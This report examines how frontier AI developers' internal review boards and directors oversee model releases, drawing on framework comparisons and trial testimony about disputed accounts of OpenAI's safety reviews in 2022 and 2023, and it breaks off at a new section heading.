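# How safety review boards at frontier AI developers can oversee releases when leaders give conflicting accounts

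## Who reviews a model before release, and where their information comes from

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test a new model for dangerous abilities and then decide internally whether to release it. A chief executive might tell a colleague that the company's lawyers have exempted a model from safety review, and the lawyers might say otherwise when the colleague asks them. OpenAI had a dispute of this kind in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo. It could happen at any developer, because the people who check a model get most of their information from the people who want to release it.

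Two different bodies at these companies are called a "board". A review board is a group inside the company, usually managers and specialists, that assesses a model before release. Its members work for the chief executive. The board of directors is the legal body that oversees the company, and it can remove the chief executive. Official names don't reliably distinguish the two. OpenAI and Microsoft called their joint review board of 2022 and 2023 the Deployment Safety Board, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board". Neither is a board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the members of G42's board as three managers responsible for AI or technology risk and the company's general counsel. Below, "review board" means the internal group and "directors" means members of the board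 of directors.

### One release, from the training team to the directors

OpenAI publishes a fairly detailed account of who reports to whom, so its review process can serve as a typical example. The main source is its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the reasoning for that rating.

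The review process starts with the team that built the model, whose members know what has changed since the last version. Someone has to use that knowledge to make the coverage decision, which is whether the model or change must go to review. OpenAI's current review board, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), settles doubtful cases, but only those it hears about. If a team describes its model as a routine update and nobody objects, the SAG has no case to settle.

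Evaluators then run automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. An evaluator can leave out a good deal without falsifying any numbers, because someone has to decide which observations are noteworthy and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. That effort matters because OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A companion document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protections against each. It also covers how well those protections work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in the information.

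It is now less clear who writes these reports. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI gave a preparedness team the job of collecting proposed safeguards from other teams and including them in its reports. The 2025 version names no author for either report. In the summer of 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

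Some evaluators now come from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company on a trial basis, under terms it outlined in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its own terms:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.
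- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. That seems right as a reading of the pledge. Still, the terms deal with omissions better than the internal route does, since a reader of Apollo's reports can at least learn that something is missing.

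OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and "all other relevant materials". If it wants more information, it can ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or get an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. It then recommends release, asks for more proof that the safeguards work, or finds them inadequate and proposes changes. The SAG sends its recommendation and reasons to OpenAI's leadership.

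The SAG's chair largely determines how much disagreement remains after that step. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The published rules on decision-making contain no provision for a dissenting member to send leadership a separate opinion, so the chief executive could receive a single recommendation from a divided group.

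"Leadership" in the framework means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision on release, accepts whatever risk remains, and can act without the SAG's participation. The same person is also the directors' main source of information. Under the framework, the directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports and information from leadership. The flow of information to the directors is most vulnerable here, because one person can make a decision and also tell the directors what the reviewers thought of it.

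OpenAI has promised the SSC other sources of information. After the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a 2024 model, OpenAI said the committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This contact lets directors hear from evaluators directly, though the evaluators still work for the chief executive.

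A model must also now pass two safety reviews, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. This gives reviewers an earlier look at the model. But OpenAI writes in the same post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under the 2025 framework the SAG assesses every covered deployment. The looser wording may only reflect the many small decisions during training that the SAG never had to see. It could also let a manager conclude that a particular determination does not need SAG review.

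OpenAI describes its lawyers' role in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The legal department oversees changes to the newer framework, and the company runs continuing legal and compliance reviews. Neither framework gives lawyers the power to exempt a model from review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

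The two frameworks, however, use different tests to decide which models they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet legal definitions, some of which depend on the amount of computing power. The Preparedness Framework applies based on what a model might be able to do. So a lawyer could correctly advise that a model falls outside the statute, and an executive could pass this on as "legal says it doesn't need review", even though the Preparedness Framework might still require one. A second-hand report like this, meaning one person's statement of what another said or decided, can be wrong without anyone lying.

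### Who sits on these bodies

OpenAI's two main safety bodies belong to different organizations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's directors, while the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a group of company leaders from the business it reviews.

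When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the SSC in 2024, OpenAI listed the other members as Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Altman, the chief executive, was therefore on the committee that oversaw his own safety decisions until he left the committee later that year. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that by November 2025 the committee had four members, including Kolter as chair and Nakasone, a retired general. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government.

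Kolter is not a director of the for-profit, but he can attend all its board meetings and has access to the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on that board. These rights let two members of the committee compare what management tells the for-profit's directors with what it tells the committee. The two boards are not fully separate, since Taylor chairs both.

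It is unclear how much the committee can investigate on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group can hire staff. Without staff, a committee of part-time directors has to rely on management for most of its information. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

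OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for following the European code, has its own directors, who oversee the most serious risks for European purposes. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, management presents material changes to the framework to both these directors and the SSC. Reporting to more groups creates more opportunities for accounts to differ, but also for someone to notice the differences.

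Anthropic relies on a single officer where OpenAI has a group. Stelling and colleagues describe the arrangement in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions. They both share their decisions with the directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Before Anthropic goes ahead with a deployment, the trust also receives the Safeguards Report itself, with internal and any external feedback.

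The trustees could therefore compare the executives' decision with the evidence behind it, which is useful if the two do not match. Staff could also report breaches anonymously to the officer, and Anthropic committed to a process for taking complaints about the officer's conduct to the directors. However, Anthropic had no standing advisory group like the SAG. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them, and an officer who did both would be partly checking their own work.

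The other large developers document much less. These descriptions also come from the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025:

- **Google DeepMind** referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, without making clear whether they advise or oversee.
- **Microsoft** delegated risk decisions to designated senior executives and had a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose duties it did not clearly define. It also placed its framework under the company's independent internal audit.
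- **Meta** mentioned a specific leadership team and consultation across disciplines, but no committee of directors with responsibility for AI risk.
- **xAI** undertook to review regularly whether it was following its own framework. It described no structured way of reporting risks to senior management or the directors.

Amazon, by contrast, was unusually specific about one step. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the evaluators report to the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. All three therefore get the finding first-hand, including the senior vice president, who perhaps has the most to lose from it.

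### What twelve published frameworks document

These descriptions come from a wider study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, who scored the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

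Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and such a company would have scored 75%, so most companies had not adopted governance practices already in use at others.

Three of the governance criteria bear directly on whether directors can get information from someone other than the executives who want a release. For having a board committee that oversees risk, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. For having an executive whose job is risk, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and eight scored 0%. For internal audit, Microsoft scored highest at 50%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0%.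 The table gives the results from Stelling and colleagues for the six developers described above.

| Developer | Governance overall | Risk committee of directors | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
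| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |

None of the six developers' arrangements is strong in every column. OpenAI's is the most uneven. Its directors had a committee with wide rights to ask questions, but its framework described no risk executive or internal auditor who could answer those questions independently.

Some of these scores depend on how the researchers classified each company's governance bodies. They gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, because of the SAG, but 0% for having a management risk committee. G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee because of its group of managers, which looks fairly similar to the SAG. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third overall. These issues don't overturn the main finding, because zeros for risk officers and internal audit are too common for a few disputed classifications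 to matter much.

The larger limit is that the researchers scored documents, so a company with good internal checks but a thin framework would score badly, and one that ignored its detailed framework would score well. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's test results. Including other evidence can change the results considerably. Meta (21%) scored just above Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

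Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a process exists, not whether it works. A company could earn credit for hiring outside auditors even if they lacked the independence to find anything. OpenAI scored 90% for its committee of directors because the committee has a published right to demand reports from leadership. The score would be the same even if those reports left out every unfavorable result.

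## What OpenAI's reviewers and directors were told in 2022 and 2023

On three occasions in 2022 and 2023, people overseeing OpenAI's releases reportedly got wrong or incomplete information about safety reviews. All three involved Sam Altman. In the winter of 2022, he reportedly told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also didn't tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB approved it. In 2023, he told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, gave her a different account.

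Most of the public evidence comes from one reporter and one lawsuit. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal interviewed dozens of insiders for a biography of Altman, and her newspaper published an excerpt in March 2025. The lawsuit is Musk v. Altman. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The court treated the directors' removal of Altman in November 2023 as relevant, so lawyers could ask former directors and executives under oath why they had stopped trusting him, although the suit was not about review boards.

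The reporting and the testimony overlap a good deal because the witnesses are also the people Hagey wrote about. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director at the time, testified that he had not spoken to her, but others may have. Agreement between the article and the trial is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi calls Hagey's article by far the best-researched account and adds that anonymous sources have confirmed his own version of events, but those sources could be the same few people.

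### Three GPT-4 enhancements, one approval

In the winter of 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Helen Toner, a director who researched AI safety at Georgetown University, later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

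This is the easiest of the three disputes to check, at least in principle. A director can find out whether the DSB approved a change by comparing the chief executive's claim with the DSB's decisions, which requires no technical judgment. Toner was also well placed to know what Altman had claimed, because she sat on the board that received the assurance.

The count of three enhancements claimed and one approved has a weakness as evidence, because it reached the public through a reporter, Hagey. Toner's sworn testimony, at least as quoted in the trial coverage, was broader. Asked why the directors voted to remove Altman, she cited "the pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight and his "manipulation of board processes", in extracts reprinted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She also said that no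 single action led to the vote, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) note in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Her testimony is consistent with the story about the enhancements, but it is not the source of the count.

One possible innocent explanation is that Altman came away from a friendly discussion with the DSB thinking that it had said yes. The DSB seems to have been fairly informal at first. Toner said in her deposition that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This explanation is speculation, and it would only account for what Altman believed. If Hagey's numbers are right, the directors still believed that two changes had passed a review when they hadn't.

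### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft, one of the two companies behind the DSB, deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, described the incident at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on everyone to follow. Her concern is sensible, because if a partner can ignore the process for a low-risk model without consequences, nobody has much reason to expect the process to hold for a high-risk one. The "Critical" rating of OpenAI's Astra model makes her point look stronger now than it would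 have in 2022.

Campbell, a witness called by Musk's lawyers, conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. That may weaken Musk's position as a critic, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped the review.

Her testimony is good evidence that the test happened before the DSB had evaluated the model. She wasn't a director, so it isn't evidence of what Altman told the directors. Hagey is again the source for that, and reported that Altman did not tell them about the test.

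An omission is harder to prove than a false statement, because someone has to show that Altman knew about the test and had an occasion to report it. He presumably had one, since the directors met regularly, but it's less clear when he learned of the test.

The directors' other complaints from that winter make an innocent lapse somewhat less likely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said, according to Robertson and colleagues, who followed the testimony as it was played in court. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, summarized her testimony as a claim that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments. Toner concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

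Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so a reader might discount her testimony if it stood alone, but on this point it matches Toner's.

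Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said that OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to resist pressure from investors, and that it could do so only if the company's leaders kept its directors informed. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial day by day, reports that she described resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The coverage does not connect that remark to India or to the GPT-4 enhancements. The remark is evidence of how the directors felt by late 2023, and they could have been wrong about any particular case.

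### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The dispute over its review is the best documented of the three, but its evidence is also the easiest to overstate.

In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She then checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She said the two men's accounts "were not the same thing", so she made sure the model went through the DSB to be safe. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, "as you understand it", she said no.

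Murati's last answer made headlines, but it is less informative than the others. She knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she did not hear any exchange between Altman and the lawyers. Her "no" was a conclusion she drew from the mismatch between the two accounts, as she had been invited to do.

Hagey's version is more damaging to Altman than Murati's sworn account. As Al-Sibai recounts it in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Altman's claim appears in a screenshot of a Slack message, and Kwon, the lawyer, told Murati that he had never said any such thing. Murati's sworn wording, that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing", would also fit a case in which Kwon had given some advice and Altman had overstated it. Both versions rely on Murati for Kwon's answer, so his own message or testimony would be better evidence than either.

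### What Sutskever's memo adds

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for it. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

That section is not a second source for the GPT-4 Turbo episode. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about the section in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He said that all the screenshots in it came from Murati, and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but in hindsight he had known only second-hand.

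Sutskever had relied on Murati elsewhere in the memo too. It included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

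Sutskever had his own reasons to want Altman gone. He told Eddy that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he thought the memo justified firing him. By the time of the deposition he also had reasons to favor OpenAI, because he still had a financial stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His admission about second-hand knowledge helped OpenAI's case, but it is believable because it concerns a gap in his own work that he had no obvious reason to invent, and it fits what he said about where the screenshots came from.

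So the evidence for this episode is much better for some parts than for others.

| Part of the episode | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model | Murati's sworn testimony, plus the Slack screenshot that Al-Sibai describes | Strong |
| Kwon's account differed from Altman's | Murati's sworn testimony about her own conversation with Kwon | Fairly strong |
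| Kwon denied ever having said it | Hagey's reporting | Moderate |
| The model went to the DSB | Murati's sworn testimony that she made sure of it | Fairly strong |
| Altman knew that what he said was false | An inference from the mismatch | Weak |
| Altman wanted the model to skip review | Sutskever's belief in 2023, which he later said was second-hand | Weak |

### Could Altman and Kwon both have been right?

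Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer. If he had already changed jobs when Altman wrote to Murati, "legal" might have meant somebody else. Altman's message and Kwon's statement to Murati that he had given no such advice could then both have been accurate, because the advice would have come from another lawyer.

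The accounts differ on whom Altman cited. Murati's testimony refers to the "legal department", Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey to "an OpenAI lawyer", and the memo's section title to "Jason's opinion". Hagey's version is the hardest to explain as a mix-up, because in it Murati asked the same lawyer Altman had cited. The original Slack message would show whether Altman named anyone.

Altman may also have received narrow legal advice and described it to Murati as a general exemption, though nobody in the published testimony says so. That would still have misled her, and if she had believed him, the model might not have gone to the DSB.

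### How far to trust Murati

Murati's reliability matters most because so much depends on her account. She was under oath, and she said her complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was part of a broader concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When a lawyer asked whether she had seen Altman as candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "not always", after what a reporter in the courtroom described as a very long pause. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes that exchange in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

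Murati's account calls for some caution because she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and she briefly replaced Altman as chief executive when the directors removed him in 2023. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which a witness trying to damage Altman would probably not have volunteered. Peters reports that she called her criticism "completely management related". She was saying that Altman made her difficult job harder, without accusing him of a campaign against safety review. Musk's side drew a stronger conclusion from her testimony than she seems to have intended.

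According to Al-Sibai, Murati told Toner that Altman refused for weeks to meet her without a human resources representative present, and relented only after she agreed to keep some information from the directors. Sutskever's memo has a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati, which mentions that a colleague named Diane Yoon attended meetings between Murati and Altman. Sutskever testified that he never asked Yoon about it. If the allegation is true, Altman was discouraging the one executive who had caught the GPT-4 Turbo mismatch from telling the directors what she knew. But like much of the memo, the allegation relies on Murati's account, and Yoon, the obvious other witness, has not been heard from so far.

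The directors still learned of this, but indirectly. In 2023, Sutskever called Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati, who described her experiences. The two executives later sent the independent directors files of evidence. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He testified that he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about his conduct] disappear". This secrecy is understandable, but it gave Altman no chance to answer the memo's claims before the directors acted on them.

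### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip review?

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, gave a different account from Murati's. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

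Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was answering on the assumption that Molo would prove his facts, and that deciding the facts was not Schizer's job. His answer therefore does not confirm that the release bypassed the DSB. Murati's testimony contradicts the first half of Molo's account, since she says she made sure the model was reviewed. On the available evidence, her version is more credible because she was there.

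Schizer's answer is useful even without the part about the missing review. He thought a false statement about safety review was serious in itself, because safe AI is central to OpenAI's mission. Directors can't oversee safety reviews if they have to wonder whether each report about them is true. This seems right to me in principle, but whether it applies to Altman depends on the parts of the table marked "weak".

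### What Altman and OpenAI answered, and what the jury decided

OpenAI's best answer came from Eddy's questions to Sutskever, who wrote the memo. They showed that he had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether the model went to the DSB, and could not say what Altman wanted. This is an effective reply to the memo but a much weaker one to Murati, who did speak to Kwon.

Altman has been less specific, at least in the answers that reporters quote. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said it "will be a better question for them". When he testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyers cross-examined him and used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility. Axios reports that Altman told the jury Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly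 an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives are a good reason to be careful with his lawyers' version, but they don't explain why Altman and Kwon gave Murati different accounts, or why Toner found one approval where Altman had reported three.

Some of the witnesses against Altman also criticized the directors' conduct. Murati said that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. She feared that the company would fall apart. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo, he had suggested several people the directors might talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had followed up. These criticisms of how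 the directors used their information are fair. They could have learned more about GPT-4 Turbo from a call of a few minutes to Kwon than they did from the memo.

In May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury decided Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, but it did not have to decide what happened in any of the three episodes, which were only evidence in the case. A juror could have believed everything Murati said about GPT-4 Turbo and still rejected Musk's claims. Neither the verdict nor the testimony is therefore a finding on whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews.

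### Who caught each problem

Altman's account of the GPT-4 enhancements is best described as a false assurance, a term that covers an honest mistake as well as a lie. He reported approvals that the DSB had not given, and Toner found out when she learned that it had approved only one of the three changes. The India test was an omission, and the directors learned of the test from someone else. The GPT-4 Turbo case involves a disputed second-hand report. Altman told Murati what the lawyers had supposedly decided, and she asked Kwon and found that his account did not match.

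Murati's check is the only one of the three that we know changed what happened to a model, because she sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB. She was also in the best position to check, since she worked with Kwon and could ask him. The independent directors had fewer chances to hear things first-hand. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

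## Which models must be reviewed, and who decides

Altman's disputed message about GPT-4 Turbo concerned a coverage decision, which determines whether a model or change must go to review. Every later safeguard depends on this decision, because a review board can't object to a model it hasn't seen.

A bad decision about which models to review is also harder to find afterwards than a bad test. If an evaluator underestimates a model, a colleague can reread the report, but a manager who decides that an update is too small to need review may leave no record except the release itself.

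### Six possible triggers

A rule can tie review to any of six events or conditions. Some are matters of fact on which two people with the same records should agree, and others call for judgment.

| Trigger | What someone has to establish | Fact or judgment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Whether the company trained a new model from the start | Mostly fact | Large gains from further training of an old model |
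| Compute threshold | How much computing power went into training | Fact, apart from disputes over counting | Capable models that needed little computing power |
| Capability threshold | What the model could do or help someone do | Judgment | Abilities that testers failed to draw out |
| Material change | Whether a change alters the risk | Judgment | Changes with effects that the team did not expect |
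| New product or country | Whether new people can use the model, or use it in a new way | Fact | Changes to the model behind an existing product |
| Internal use | Whether employees or automated agents are using the model | Fact, until the rule adds a word like "large-scale" | Harm during testing, before anyone calls it use |

A capability threshold comes closest to what people worry about, but it is partly circular. The threshold is supposed to determine whether a model gets tested, yet nobody knows whether the model has crossed it until someone runs the tests. A developer can avoid this by using a forecast instead of a measurement, though the decision then depends on whoever makes the forecast. Computing power is much easier to establish, but it is a poor guide to danger when a company can make an old model far more capable with further training or better tools.

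Another advantage of factual triggers is that an outsider can apply them later. An auditor with a list of releases can see that a product launched in a new country without a review, but would struggle to prove that a manager should have called a change "significant". The most dependable rule would probably use facts to decide which models go to the review board and leave the judgments to the board.

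### What OpenAI's two frameworks cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, mostly relies on judgment. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks with some independence) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company
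- any significant change in the conditions of use of an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability

OpenAI defines "frontier model" only by giving o1 and o3 as examples, so even the most factual-looking item on the list leaves room for argument. The item on incremental updates has a different problem. A team discovers unexpected gains by testing an update, so a team that expects none and doesn't test has no reason to tell anyone.

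The framework can also apply to models still in training. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company will choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model) and apply the framework to it.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which uses legal definitions, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, "and in some cases internally", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI "may from time to time" run a lighter evaluation when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. This evaluation checks whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The framework assigns nobody to decide doubtful cases about coverage, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves them to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

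*Not For Private Gain (2026)*, a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have opposed parts of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. The criticism is largely fair on coverage. The lawyers point out that the older framework applies to internal models and makes the SAG responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, while the newer one largely concerns external releases and gives the SAG a smaller role.

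But the newer framework is broader in some ways. It counts a risk as severe if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A model could therefore fall under either framework without falling under the other.

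### What the law and other developers require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses systemic risk. A lawyer can settle most questions about these thresholds with a good compute estimate from the training team.

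Neither California's SB 53 nor the European code of practice gives a company's internal review board the right to see every model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployments, and the code requires signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk than one with a precise framework, which seems to be the wrong incentive.

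Under the European code, OpenAI must also keep its report on each covered model up to date. It commits to considering an update every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The first and third exceptions depend on judgment, and the second depends on management's release schedule.

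A company can set numerical thresholds for "material change", as other developers have done. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026 required a full assessment when a model had gained fourfold in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

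The time limits are the most useful part of these rules because a manager cannot avoid a six-month deadline by describing each update as minor. A deadline is also easier to check than effective compute, which takes some judgment to estimate.

### OpenAI's promised new version

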